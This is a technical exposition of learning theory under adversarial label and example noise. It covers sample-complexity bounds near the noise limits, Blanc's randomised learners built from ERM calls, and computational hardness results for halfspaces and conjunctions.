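A class of finite VC dimension therefore stays learnable under either kind of noise, to any error above the limit. Bshouty and colleagues showed that under nasty noise the number of examples needed is polynomial in 1/(ε − 2η) and the usual parameters. ERM runs the same way whether the noise is malicious, nasty or agnostic, and it does not use the value of η. Blanc notes that ERM is optimal for all three among learners with deterministic hypotheses, so a learner cannot lower the limit by choosing a deterministic hypothesis from outside C, though doing so may save running time.

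### The price of coming close

A learner that aims for an error slightly above the limit has to resolve nearly tied labels, which takes a lot of data. In the malicious noise example with η = 0.05, if the disputed score of 40 has probability 0.06 instead of 0.0526, true labels on it make up 5.7% of the sample and false ones 5%. In 1,000 examples that is 57 against 50 on average, but the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 10, so the false labels outnumber the true ones about a quarter of the time. The learner needs about 11,800 examples for the true labels to outnumber the false ones 99% of the time. If the score has probability 0.053, true labels make up 5.035% of the sample against 5% for false ones, and the learner needs about 4.4 million examples for the same reliability.

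In general, let Δ be the distance between the actual noise rate and the highest rate that a learner with error ε could tolerate:

Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η.

If the disputed input has probability ε, the true labels lead by about Δn in a sample of n, while random variation in the lead is about √(2εn). The lead stands out only when n is well above ε/Δ². In *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that any learner for a class of VC dimension d needs a number of examples of order

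ε/Δ² + d/Δ.

The near-tie accounts for ε/Δ². The other term, d/Δ, arises because an adversary can use all its corruption on one disputed input and leave the rest of the data clean. If the learner guesses wrong on that input, only about Δ of its permitted error remains for everything else, and learning a class of dimension d from clean data to an error of Δ takes a sample of order d/Δ. Gentile and Helmbold (1998) sharpened the bound by comparing how much information about the target a successful learner needs with how much a corrupted sample can provide. Their bound also grows with log(1/δ).

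ERM can need more than this, of order dε/Δ² examples, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in the 1999 journal version of their paper. Suppose the adversary reads the whole sample before corrupting it, and the class can label d rare inputs, with total probability 2ε, in every possible way. By chance, some of these inputs appear less often in the sample than expected. The adversary takes the half with the fewest genuine copies and tries to outvote the true labels on those inputs only. This half still has probability about ε, so if the adversary succeeds, ERM's error is about ε. The adversary would otherwise be about Δn false examples short, but chance has removed a number of genuine copies of order √(dεn). If that number exceeds Δn, the adversary succeeds, so ERM is safe only once n is large compared with dε/Δ².

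A generalisation bound by Li, Long and Srinivasan, which Blanc uses, gives a nearly matching guarantee. Close to the limit, ERM succeeds with a sample of order (ε/Δ²)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)). Other learners do better than ERM for some classes. For unions of at most d intervals on the line, for example, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found an efficient learner whose sample size is close to the general lower bound.

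The table applies these formulas to a class of VC dimension 10 under malicious noise at η = 0.05. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so the growth down each column is more informative than any single entry.

| Target error ε | Distance Δ | Clean data, d/ε | Any learner, ε/Δ² + d/Δ | ERM, dε/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0409 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 0.06 | 0.0066 | 170 | 2,900 | 14,000 |
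| 0.055 | 0.0021 | 180 | 17,000 | 120,000 |
| 0.053 | 0.0003 | 190 | 510,000 | 4,800,000 |

Cutting the target error from 10% to 5.3% less than doubles the sample size needed with clean data. With malicious noise, the lower bound on sample size grows about 1,700-fold, and the sample size ERM needs grows about 8,000-fold. In practice, a learner that faces 5% malicious noise should plan on an error of 6% or 7%, because removing the last fraction of a percentage point takes more data than all the earlier reductions combined.

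Far from the limit, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε as it does for clean data, only with a larger constant. Kearns and Li proved that if η is below ε/4 and the class is finite, a learner can choose any concept that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the sample, even if another concept has fewer disagreements. Their proof shows that (24/ε)(ln|C| + ln(2/δ)) examples of each label are enough. For 1,000 concepts, ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.01, that is about 1,400 positive and 1,400 negative examples.

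### The objection about heavy inputs

Blanc's complaint about heavy inputs is partly justified, because both impossibility proofs depend on a single heavy input. Suppose instead that the examiners record scores to many decimal places, and the disputed scores are spread between 40 and 41 with a total probability of 0.0526. The adversary spreads its false labels over the same range, so the labels there still split evenly. A learner can now output a hypothesis that alternates between "pass" and "fail" in very thin stripes across the range. Whether the pass mark is 40 or 41, this hypothesis is wrong on about half of the range, so its error is about 2.6%. The learner can't do this with a single heavy input, because a deterministic hypothesis must give that input one label.

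Blanc generalizes this. If no input has probability above p, an efficient procedure converts a hypothesis that outputs probabilities into a deterministic one, adding error of order √(p ln(1/δ)). When p is very small, deterministic hypotheses can therefore come close to the lower error limits of hypotheses that output probabilities. With p at one in a million and δ = 0.01, the added error is about 0.2 percentage points, up to a constant. With p at one in ten thousand, it is about 2 points, which cancels most of the gain in the exam example.

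Without heavy inputs, η/(1 − η) and 2η are therefore no longer limits for every deterministic learner, but they remain limits for ERM. Let the disputed range have probability 0.052, slightly less than before. If the true pass mark is 40, correctly labelled examples from the range now make up 4.94% of the sample and falsely labelled ones 5%. Given enough data, ERM chooses a pass mark of 41 or very close to it, and its error is about 5.2% even though no single score is common. In this way, an adversary can push ERM's error arbitrarily close to 5.26%. Finely measured data therefore does not protect ERM, and only learners that use hypotheses outside the class benefit from the absence of heavy inputs.

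The heavy input may also be realistic. Two messages are the same input if the classifier receives the same features for both, so a spam filter that reduces each message to ten yes/no features has at most 1,024 different inputs, and some of them may well account for several per cent of the mail. But an input this common is also the easiest kind to check by hand, and one trusted label for a score of 40 would remove the ambiguity in both proofs. The PAC model gives the learner no trusted labels, whereas most people who maintain a classifier could obtain some.

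## How hypotheses that output probabilities lower the error

The limits of η/(1 − η) and 2η hold for learners that must always give a score of 40 the same label. A randomised hypothesis instead assigns each input a probability of "pass" and outputs "pass" with that probability, choosing afresh each time. Its error is still the probability that it mislabels a fresh clean example, but that probability is now taken over the random choice of label as well as the draw of the example.

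In the malicious-noise example at η = 0.05, a score of 40 has probability 5.26%, and its labels in the training data split evenly. A hypothesis that labels this score by a fair coin toss is wrong on it half the time, so its error is 2.63% whether the pass mark is 40 or 41. No other probability does better. A hypothesis that outputs "pass" with probability q has error (1 − q) × 5.26% when the pass mark is 40 and q × 5.26% when it is 41, and the larger of these is at least 2.63%. Under malicious noise, a randomised hypothesis therefore cannot guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η).

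A learner that tosses its coin only once, during training, gains nothing because its hypothesis is still deterministic. The randomised hypothesis has an error of 2.63% after every training run.

### A question left open in 1999

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved this floor in the 1999 version of their paper and also looked for learners that reach it. They could get arbitrarily close with a strategy based on memorising labels, but it used a sample larger than the whole domain, so it is no help to a filter with 100 yes/no features, which has 2^100 possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached an error of 6/7 of the deterministic limit, or 4.5% instead of 5.3% at η = 0.05. This learner still has to solve a hard combinatorial problem, and a fast ERM routine does not seem to make it fast.

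They asked whether a learner could reach one half with a sample of reasonable size, and said the question did not look easy. It stayed open until April 2026, when Blanc constructed a learner that does this with only a modest number of ERM calls.

### One loss for every possible target

Write the labels as +1 for "pass" and −1 for "fail", and describe a randomised hypothesis h by a function h̄ from inputs to the interval [−1, 1]. On input x the hypothesis says +1 with probability (1 + h̄(x))/2, so 0 stands for a fair coin and ±1 for a definite label. For a sample S and a concept c, Blanc defines the loss

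ℓ_S(c, h̄) = average over (x, y) in S of [ c(x)y · (2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y ].

The bracket is simpler than it looks. Where c agrees with the label y, it equals 2 − 2h̄(x)y, which is four times the probability that h gets the example wrong. Where c disagrees with y, it equals −2 whatever h does. The loss is therefore zero or less exactly when

mistakes of h on the examples that fit c ≤ ½ × (number of examples that contradict c),

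counting mistakes on average over the coin tosses.

Suppose a hypothesis h satisfies this condition for every concept c in the class, including the true target, which fits every genuine example. If the adversary corrupted k of the n examples, at most k contradict the target, so h makes at most k/2 mistakes on the examples that fit the target. Those include all n − k genuine examples. With 50 corrupted examples out of 1,000, h makes at most 25 mistakes on the 950 genuine ones, an error of at most 2.63%. The learner cannot tell which examples are genuine, but it does not need to, because the condition covers every subset of the data that some concept in the class fits perfectly. It does not need to know η either.

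In the exam example, a typical sample has 900 scores of 80 marked "pass", 50 scores of 40 marked "pass" and 50 scores of 40 marked "fail". A pass mark of 40 contradicts the 50 "fail" labels, so h may make at most 25 mistakes on the other 950 examples and must call a score of 40 a pass at least half the time. A pass mark of 41 contradicts the 50 "pass" labels on scores of 40, so by the same reasoning h must call that score a pass at most half the time. To meet both conditions, h must label a score of 40 by flipping a fair coin.

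A large class imposes many such conditions. To prove that a single hypothesis can satisfy them all, Blanc considers a game in which the learner picks h̄, an opponent picks c, and the learner's loss is ℓ_S(c, h̄). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the learner can respond to every probability distribution over concepts with some h̄ whose average loss is at most zero, then a single h̄ has loss at most zero, or arbitrarily close to it, against every concept. Responding to a known distribution is much easier because h̄ can depend on that distribution.

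Fix such a distribution and treat it as a weighted vote. Let t be the average label that the concepts give to x, so that a vote of 60% for +1 and 40% for −1 gives t = 0.2. If the learner answers with h̄(x) = g(t), its average loss on an example (x, y) is 2ty − g(t)(t + y). This is at most zero for both possible labels when

2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

At t = 0.2 the bounds are 1/3 and 1/2, so the hypothesis should output +1 with a probability between 67% and 75%. This probability has to exceed the majority's share of the vote but stay below 1. Once the majority reaches two thirds, the hypothesis can also always output the majority label.

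The hypothesis must also be simple enough for its error on the sample to carry over to fresh inputs, so Blanc builds it from concepts in the class. With probability 16/19, it outputs the majority label on x of seven concepts drawn at random according to their weights. Otherwise, it outputs the label of a single concept drawn the same way. Both bounds have slope 2 at t = 0, so g must double a slight lean in the vote. A majority of five multiplies it by only 1.875 and a majority of seven by 2.19, but the mixture multiplies it by exactly 2 and keeps g within the bounds everywhere. On a 60–40 vote, the hypothesis outputs +1 with probability 69%. The class of all majorities of seven concepts has VC dimension of order d, so the sample does not have to grow faster than d.

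### Finding the hypothesis with ERM

The minimax theorem guarantees that a good hypothesis exists but gives no practical way to find it. The algorithm that finds one keeps a set of weights on concepts and adjusts them:

1. Put all the weight on any one concept.
2. Form the hypothesis from the current weights, using the majority-of-seven recipe.
3. Find the concept with the highest loss. If that loss is at most ε, stop and output the hypothesis.
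4. Otherwise, in round r, scale down all the weights, give the freed fraction 2/(r + 2) to that concept, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 uses ERM. The concept with the highest loss is the one that disagrees least with the sample when each example has weight 2 − h̄(x)y. This weight ranges from 1, when the current hypothesis gives the recorded label probability 1, to 3, when it gives that label probability 0. The learner draws a new dataset from the sample in proportion to these weights so that it can use an ordinary ERM routine.

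On the exam data, the algorithm starts from a pass mark of 40, so the first hypothesis labels a score of 40 a pass with probability 100%. A pass mark of 41 then has a loss of 0.1, so the algorithm moves two thirds of the weight to it, and the probability of "pass" drops to 20%. In the next rounds the probability is 80%, 31% and 69%, and the swings keep shrinking as it approaches 50%.

Blanc proves that the algorithm stops after O(1/ε) rounds, each with one ERM call. The proof shows that the updates are steps of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard procedure for minimising a convex function. Blanc found this link with the help of ChatGPT-5. The constant in the proof is large, so at ε = 0.01 the bound allows up to 64,000 calls. The algorithm is fast only if the ERM routine is fast, and many classes lack a fast one.

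In these bounds, the excess error ε is the amount by which the error may exceed the floor. To reach an error of ½ · η/(1 − η) + ε, the learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. For a class of VC dimension d = 10, with η = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the error is 3.6% and d/ε² is 100,000 examples. The corresponding formula for ERM gave 120,000 examples for an error of 5.5%. Both sample sizes omit constants, so the comparison is rough, but the gain in accuracy does not seem to require much more data.

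A learner that accepts a slightly larger multiple of the noise term, such as 0.51 instead of 0.5, needs only on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. This reduction matters mainly when contamination is rare. At η = 0.001, a useful excess error is also around 0.001, so 1/ε² is a million. Accepting a multiple of 0.6 instead of 0.5 reduces this factor to roughly ten thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors.

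### Nasty noise and the price of not knowing the distribution

The same learner works under nasty noise. Suppose the adversary chose and replaced 50 of 1,000 examples. The hypothesis still makes at most 25 mistakes on the 950 that survive, because the counting argument doesn't require the corrupted examples to be chosen at random. It may be wrong on all 50 replaced originals, which the learner never saw. The total is at most 75 mistakes on the 1,000 clean examples, or 7.5%. In general, the error is at most 3η/2 + ε, with the same sample size and number of ERM calls as before.

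The two-pass-mark argument does not show whether this is the best possible. Under nasty noise, the disputed score of 40 has probability 10%, and guessing its label with a fair coin gives an error of 5%. So the lower bound that Bshouty and colleagues had proved for randomised hypotheses was η, while ERM achieves 2η, and nobody had closed the gap. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) defined success under nasty noise as an error within a small margin of 2η, and Blanc credits them with posing the gap again as an open question. The best possible error for a distribution-free learner is 3η/2, so neither earlier bound was tight.

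The lower bound needs a class that shatters many inputs. Suppose a spam filter sorts mail by template, there are 1,003 templates, and any combination of them may be spam. Two templates matter:

- Template A makes up 4.91% of genuine mail.
- Template B, which the adversary picks at random from all the others, makes up 5%.
- Each of the remaining 1,001 templates makes up 0.09%.

The adversary replaces every genuine example of B. Nearly all become copies of A with the wrong label, and the rest become examples of B with the wrong label, which make up exactly 0.09% of the sample. This moves 5% of the probability mass, so even a TV adversary can do it.

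In the data that reach the learner, A makes up 9.82% of the mail, with its labels split evenly. The other 1,002 templates each have a frequency of 0.09% and a consistent label. One of them, B, has a false label and is really 5% of the mail, but the learner can't tell which one it is. Going against the label of a random one of these templates adds about 18 times as much error on average as trusting it, so the best learner trusts all 1,002 labels and guesses at random on A. Its error is 5% from B plus half of A's true share of 4.91%, or about 7.5%.

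The construction gives a weaker lower bound on the error for classes of smaller VC dimension. At η = 0.05, Blanc's formula gives a bound of 7.0% for a VC dimension of 100 and 5% for 21, which is no more than the two-pass-mark argument gives. For classes of small VC dimension, the proof therefore does not rule out an error below 3η/2. For large classes, it also shows that randomised hypotheses cannot reduce the extra error in Blanc and colleagues' conversion from malicious to nasty noise, a question they had left open.

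Suppose the learner also knows the true frequencies of the templates. It can then tell that B should be 5% of the mail but is almost absent from the training data, and that A is twice as common there as it should be. If it labels both templates by a fair coin toss, its error is half of 9.91%, or about 5%. The distribution-free error is 2.5 points higher, or η/2 in general, because the learner does not know D.

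Blanc proves that a learner that knows D can always reach error η + ε with a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². For each concept c, the learner estimates how many corruptions the adversary would have needed if c were the target. Take any region F of the input space. If c were the target, no clean example would contradict it, so only a share Pr_D[F] of a clean sample would either contradict c or fall in F. If the received sample has a larger share of such examples, the adversary must have created the difference. The estimate for c is the largest difference over a suitable family of regions. In the template example, let F be everything except B. When c is the true target, the whole received sample either lies in F or contradicts c, compared with 95% of genuine mail, so the estimate is the full 5%.

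The learner then outputs a hypothesis whose distance from each concept is at most the estimate for that concept. Another minimax argument shows that such a hypothesis exists. The adversary can corrupt at most an η fraction of the training data, so the estimate for the true target cannot be much above η. The hypothesis's error is its distance from the true target, so it cannot be much above η either.

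The learner can use an unlabelled sample from D instead of a full description of it, provided the adversary has not corrupted the sample. The sample size needed is of order d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. A mail provider may have such data, since counting messages is easier than labelling them, but the counts must come from a source the attacker cannot edit. The learner is slow because, unlike the others, it searches by brute force. Whether a fast ERM routine would be enough to reach η is an open problem.

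### When only the labels are false

Under agnostic noise and nasty classification noise, a learner that does not know D can reach error η + ε with a randomised hypothesis, compared with 2η for a deterministic one. Blanc's learner for this case uses the same iterative method with a different loss. It needs a sample of order d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, and order 1/ε² ERM calls. It takes majorities of order 1/ε² concepts instead of seven.

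Here η is the error against the clean target c. ERM already has an error of about η against the corrupted labels f, and randomness does not lower it. In the exam example, suppose a score of 40 has probability 10% and the adversary labels it by a fair coin. Any hypothesis disagrees with f on half of these scores, so its error against f is 5%. Against the true pass mark, a definite label has an error of either 0% or 10%, while a coin toss has an error of 5% in either case.

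The table gives the lowest guaranteed error at η = 0.05 for each case.

| Setting | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 0.0526 | ½ · η/(1 − η) = 0.0263 |
| Nasty noise, D unknown | 2η = 0.10 | 3η/2 = 0.075 (large VC dimension) |
| Nasty noise, D known | 2η = 0.10 | η = 0.05 |
| Agnostic noise, error against the clean target | 2η = 0.10 | η = 0.05 |
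| Agnostic noise, error against the corrupted labels | η = 0.05 | η = 0.05 |

The agnostic learner is closely related to multiaccurate predictors, which are studied in research on algorithmic fairness. A predictor h̄ is multiaccurate if no concept in the class correlates with its errors, meaning that the average of c(x)(y − h̄(x)) is close to zero or below it for every c. For example, if the class contains the concept "this message is in Welsh" and its opposite, the predictor's average output on Welsh mail must be close to the average label there. Blanc shows that this condition is equivalent to the robust guarantee, in which h disagrees with each concept at most about as often as the data do. Existing methods for building multiaccurate predictors therefore yield agnostic learners. A spam predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the messages to which it gives a 30% chance of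 spam are labeled spam. If a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated, applying a suitable g to its outputs gives a learner for malicious noise, but this takes more data and more ERM calls.

### Hypotheses from outside the class

ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it always outputs a concept from the class. Its natural randomised counterpart would draw a concept at random from the class each time. Blanc shows that this cannot achieve any of the improved bounds, even for a class of VC dimension 1 and with unlimited data.

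Suppose exactly one of 20 senders is a spammer, so each concept names one sender as the spammer. The noise is malicious with η = 0.05. The spammer sends no genuine mail, and the other 19 senders send equal amounts. The adversary uses its examples to submit messages from the spammer marked "not spam", so the learner receives equal amounts of mail from all 20 senders, none of it marked as spam. A mixture of concepts always names someone, so it names at least one of the 20 senders no more than 5% of the time. Since the senders all look alike in the data, that sender may be the spammer. If so, the mixture names an innocent sender at least 95% of the time. Each innocent sender sends 1/19 of the genuine mail, so the error is at least 0.95/19 = 5%, nearly twice the floor of 2.63%.

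A classifier that clears all 20 senders would make no mistakes here, but no concept in the class does that. The majority vote of seven concepts drawn at random nearly always does, because four of them rarely flag the same sender. Under agnostic noise, if the spammer sends 5% of genuine mail and the adversary marks all of the spammer's messages as legitimate, the mixture errs on 9.5% of messages and the all-clear classifier errs on 5%.

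### Why malicious and agnostic noise need different learners

No single randomised learner is optimal for both malicious and agnostic noise, as ERM is among deterministic ones. Suppose 92.5% of the training examples are scores of 80 marked "pass", 5% are scores of 40 marked "pass", and 2.5% are scores of 40 marked "fail". These data have at least two explanations:

- The pass mark is 40 and the noise is malicious with η = 0.025. The adversary added all the "fail" labels, and a score of 40 has a true probability of 5.13%. The floor is 1.28%, and to reach it the hypothesis must call a score of 40 a pass at least 75% of the time.
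- The pass mark is 41 and the noise is agnostic with η = 0.05. A score of 40 has probability 7.5%, and the adversary reversed two thirds of its labels. The floor is 5%, and to reach it the hypothesis must call a score of 40 a pass at most 67% of the time.

A learner that knows neither the type of noise nor its rate cannot satisfy both. In this example a compromise adds little error, since calling the score a pass 70% of the time gives errors of 1.54% and 5.25%. Someone who does not know which kind of noise to expect can reasonably use the malicious-noise learner. Its 3η/2 guarantee under nasty noise also covers agnostic noise, and the resulting 7.5% is still better than the 10% of a deterministic hypothesis.

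### Turning probabilities back into labels

Many users need a definite answer. An examination board cannot toss a coin for each candidate with 40 marks, and two candidates with the same score would rightly object to different results. The outputs also differ from ordinary probabilities, since a 50% chance of "pass" at a score of 40 means that the data do not settle the pass mark, not that half of the candidates with 40 marks deserve to pass.

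When no single input is common, the learner can make a randomised hypothesis deterministic with only slightly higher error. A randomised hypothesis is a program that takes an input x and some random bits. Blanc replaces those bits with the output of a fixed function of x, which the learner selects by drawing one short random seed after training. Every input then has one permanent label, and the program doesn't need to store a table of random bits. The errors average out over the many inputs, as long as the bits for any group of about log(1/δ) inputs are independent. The resulting labels can still differ arbitrarily between nearly identical inputs. This is acceptable for sorting mail but hard to defend in an exam, where one candidate with 40.3127 marks may pass while another with 40.3128 fails, even though candidates with the same recorded score get the same result.

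This doesn't work for common inputs, because a single toss decides the whole 5.26%. Those inputs need trusted labels instead. At most 1,000 inputs can have a probability of 0.1% or more each, so a person can label those by hand and leave the rest to the fixed coin tosses.

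## What polynomial-time learners can tolerate

The learners in the last two sections run ERM or a slower search, and their error guarantees don't account for running time. An efficient learner must run in time polynomial in the number of features n and in 1/ε, so it can use ERM only when ERM runs within that bound.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is fast for some classes. For example, a program can find the pass mark that disagrees with the fewest training examples by sorting the scores and trying each one. ERM is also fast for the functions in Diochnos's example, whose value depends only on the number of 1s in a bit string, because it only has to take a majority vote among the examples with each number of 1s. Kearns and Li show that this majority-vote learner tolerates a malicious noise rate of ε/8, which is within a constant factor of the limit ε/(1 + ε), and up to a constant factor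 it needs no more examples than learning from clean data does.

Halfspaces are harder to learn from corrupted data. A halfspace gives each feature a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights of the features an input has, and labels the input "spam" if the total exceeds a threshold. Each clean example gives a linear inequality that the right weights satisfy, so linear programming finds suitable weights quickly. With corrupted examples, usually no weights satisfy all the inequalities, and the learner has to choose which to discard. Trying every choice is infeasible, since there are about 10^85 ways to discard 50 examples out of 1,000.

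Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, proved that finding a halfspace that is right on even 51% of the examples is NP-hard, even when some conjunction ("has a link and mentions a prize") labels 99% of them correctly. Every conjunction is also a halfspace, so a halfspace that is right on 99% of the examples exists, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a 51% one unless P = NP. The same holds if 99% and 51% are replaced by 100% − ε and 50% + ε, for any small constant ε > 0.

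This theorem applies only to learners that must output a halfspace. Servedio's survey calls such results representation-dependent, because they might not apply to a learner that may output other kinds of classifiers. Proving hardness for learners that may output any classifier takes stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, usually ones also used in cryptography.

### Halfspaces are hard whatever the learner outputs

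*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) gives the strongest result of this kind. The result depends on the assumption that no subexponential-time algorithm can approximate quantities such as the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The security of many encryption schemes depends on similar assumptions.

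If the assumption holds, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error noticeably below 1/2, even when some halfspace errs on only a fraction exp(−(log n)^(1−c)) of the examples, for any constant c between 0 and 1. As n grows, this fraction falls faster than any power of 1/log n but more slowly than any power of 1/n. An efficient learner of high-dimensional halfspaces therefore cannot tolerate a constant noise rate, however small.

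The proof hides a simple pattern in a space of k dimensions, where k is slightly larger than log n:

1. Points come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, except that along one secret direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced slabs. Positive examples occupy one set of slabs, and negative examples occupy the slabs halfway between.
2. Anyone who knows the secret direction can separate the two kinds with a polynomial that changes sign between neighbouring slabs. A polynomial of limited degree changes sign only a limited number of times, so it gets the outer slabs wrong, but these contain very few points.
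3. If the learner's n features are all the products of the k coordinates up to that degree, the polynomial becomes a halfspace over those features. A halfspace therefore fits nearly all the data.
4. Under the lattice assumption, no fast algorithm can distinguish these data from an ordinary Gaussian cloud labelled by coin tosses. Nobody can predict coin tosses, so a fast learner with error noticeably below 1/2 would distinguish them.

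Tiegel states the theorem for agnostic learning, but it also applies to malicious noise. Suppose the best halfspace errs on a fraction η of the data. The examples it classifies correctly are clean examples from some input distribution, and the others are outliers, so the data are Huber-contaminated at rate η. A distribution-free learner that guarantees error ε under malicious noise must achieve it on that input distribution, so its error on all the data is at most ε(1 − η) + η. By the theorem, this error cannot be noticeably below 1/2, so ε must also be close to 1/2.

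*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) had already reached a similar conclusion from a less established assumption. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can certify that a random system of equations is far from solvable, where each equation fixes whether the sum of K bits is odd or even. The lattice assumption is safer because it needs only the worst instances to be hard, rather than typical ones. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (November 2026) still describes halfspaces without distributional assumptions as hard to learn agnostically, even to an error slightly better than guessing.

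### Rerunning a learner until one sample is clean

Tiegel's theorem leaves room at much lower noise rates, and halfspaces are in fact efficiently learnable when the best one errs on a fraction of order (log n)/n. Kearns and Li found a general method that reaches rates of this kind for every class with an efficient noise-free learner. Suppose such a learner uses m examples and reaches error ε/8 at least half the time. The method is as follows:

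1. Draw m fresh examples from the corrupted source and run the learner on them.
2. Repeat this many times, keeping every hypothesis.
3. Draw one more sample from the same source and output the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest of its examples.

The noise-free learner may fail completely if even one of its examples is false, but the method needs only one clean run. If each run uses a sample of m = 10,000 examples, a noise rate well below 1/m = 0.0001 needs no special treatment, because a sample probably contains no corrupted example. At the rate (ln m)/m, or about 0.00092, a sample contains about nine corrupted examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.00092)^10,000, or about one in 10,000. The learner can therefore expect one clean sample in roughly 10,000 runs, which use 100 million examples in total.

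Making success very likely takes more runs, because the learner succeeds on only half of its clean samples. With about 115,000 runs, the probability that at least one succeeds is more than 99.6%. Kearns and Li use a cruder estimate in their proof, 2m² ln(3/δ) runs, which is over a billion here at δ = 0.01 but still polynomial in m.

The test in the last step uses corrupted data, but it can still separate good hypotheses from bad ones. A hypothesis with error ε/8 disagrees with a test example with probability at most ε/8 + η, and one with error above ε does so with probability at least (1 − η)ε. If η is at most ε/8, these are at most ε/4 and at least 7ε/8, and a test sample of order (1/ε) log(r/δ) distinguishes them for all r hypotheses at once. (The adversary's choice of test examples is random here. An adversary that chooses them itself can spoil the test.) The method therefore tolerates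 a malicious noise rate of order

min(ε, (log m)/m).

Extra running time raises the tolerable corruption rate very little beyond this. Doubling the rate to 0.0018 lowers the chance of a clean sample to one in 100 million, so the learner needs 10,000 times as many runs. In general, tolerating k times the rate (ln m)/m takes about m^k runs, which is polynomial only if k is constant.

Even from clean data, learning a class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, so the method tolerates a noise rate of at most order (ε/d) log(d/ε). For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is about 0.7%, whereas ERM with unlimited time can tolerate nearly 9.1%, and the gap widens as d grows. But the method requires no knowledge of the class beyond a program that learns it from clean data. Blanc and colleagues have extended it to nasty noise at a rate of the same order.

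### Conjunctions

A conjunction is a list of requirements, called literals, that an input must meet in full, such as "has a link, mentions a prize, and is not from a known sender". Each literal requires a given feature to be present or absent. Valiant's noise-free learner starts with all 2n literals over n features and deletes every one that some positive example violates. The target's literals always survive because genuine positive examples never violate them.

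A single corrupted positive example can violate every literal of the target, causing this procedure to delete them all. The noise-tolerant version deletes a literal only if more than a fraction τ of the positive examples violate it, with τ slightly above η. Only corrupted positive examples violate the target's literals, so all of these literals survive and the hypothesis never accepts a negative input. The hypothesis may also keep literals that the target lacks, each of which wrongly rejects at most about a fraction τ of the positive inputs. A feature and its negation cannot both hold on most positive examples, so at most n literals survive and the error is at most about nτ.

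This learner therefore tolerates a corruption rate of order ε/n. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, that is about 0.1%. No learner that uses only positive examples can tolerate more than ε/(n − 1), however long it runs, so this one is optimal among them up to a constant factor.

Negative examples raise the tolerable corruption rate. Valiant's noise-free learner needs on the order of n/ε examples, and the rerunning method makes it tolerate a rate of order (ε/n) log(n/ε). Negative examples matter only in the final test, where they identify hypotheses that accept too much. For n = 100 features and ε = 0.1, the logarithm is about 7, but the constants in the two bounds differ, so the gain may be smaller.

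Kearns and Li get a rate that depends mainly on the number of literals in the target, s, rather than on n. Their learner treats the problem as one of shopping for literals:

- A good conjunction must reject nearly all the negative examples, and each literal rejects those that violate it.
- The price of a literal is the share of positive examples that violate it. Only corrupted examples violate the literals of the target, so each of these costs at most about η.
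- The learner repeatedly buys the literal that rejects the most remaining negative examples for its price. It stops when it has rejected a fraction 1 − ε/2 of them.

The target's own literals would reject enough of the negative examples while rejecting at most a fraction of about sη of the positive ones. Kearns and Li prove that the greedily chosen literals increase this fraction by at most a logarithmic factor, so the learner rarely rejects positive inputs. It tolerates an error rate of order ε/(s log((s log n)/ε)), which barely depends on the number of irrelevant features.

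### Why the output cannot stay a conjunction

The shopping problem is a version of set cover, in which one has a collection of sets, each with a cost, and must find the cheapest selection that together contains every element. Kearns and Li also reduce set cover to learning, which limits every efficient learner that must output a conjunction. Their construction has one feature per set:

1. Each element becomes a negative example that lacks exactly the features whose sets contain it. A conjunction of features rejects this example only if it includes one of those sets. A conjunction that rejects all the negative examples is therefore a selection that covers every element.
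2. For each set there is a positive example that lacks only that set's feature, and it appears with a frequency proportional to the cost of the set. All other positive examples have every feature. The rate at which a conjunction rejects positive examples is then proportional to the cost of its sets.
3. The target is the cheapest cover. The positive examples it rejects play the part of malicious noise.

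On these data, a learner that tolerates a rate of ε/r yields a cover whose total weight is at most 2r times the minimum. The greedy method for set cover comes within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of elements, and in 1993 Kearns and Li could say only that a better method would be a breakthrough. Complexity theorists have since proved that improving on this factor by any constant proportion is NP-hard. An efficient learner that outputs conjunctions can therefore tolerate a rate of at most about ε/log n for large n. The theorem of Feldman and colleagues implies that, at any constant noise rate, the same learners cannot guarantee an error noticeably below one half.

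Learners with other outputs remain possible for conjunctions, unlike for halfspaces. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2025) gives the fastest known distribution-free agnostic learner for conjunctions. It learns disjunctions, which accept an input that meets at least one of their requirements, and it also handles conjunctions because swapping the two labels turns a conjunction into a disjunction. It takes time 2^(n^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, down from 2^(n^(1/2)) for the previous best. For 1,000 features, the exponent falls from about 32 to 10, ignoring logarithmic factors.

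The learner splits the inputs by how many features they have. On inputs with at most r features, a polynomial of degree about √r approximates any disjunction of features, and fitting one takes about n^√r time. If the best disjunction accepts nearly all the inputs with more than r features, the learner accepts all of them. Otherwise, it guesses an input with more than r features that the disjunction rejects. None of that input's features can appear in the disjunction, so the learner discards them and starts again with the rest. Each guess removes more than r features, so there can be at most n/r guesses. Setting r = n^(2/3) makes both √r and n/r equal to n^(1/3).

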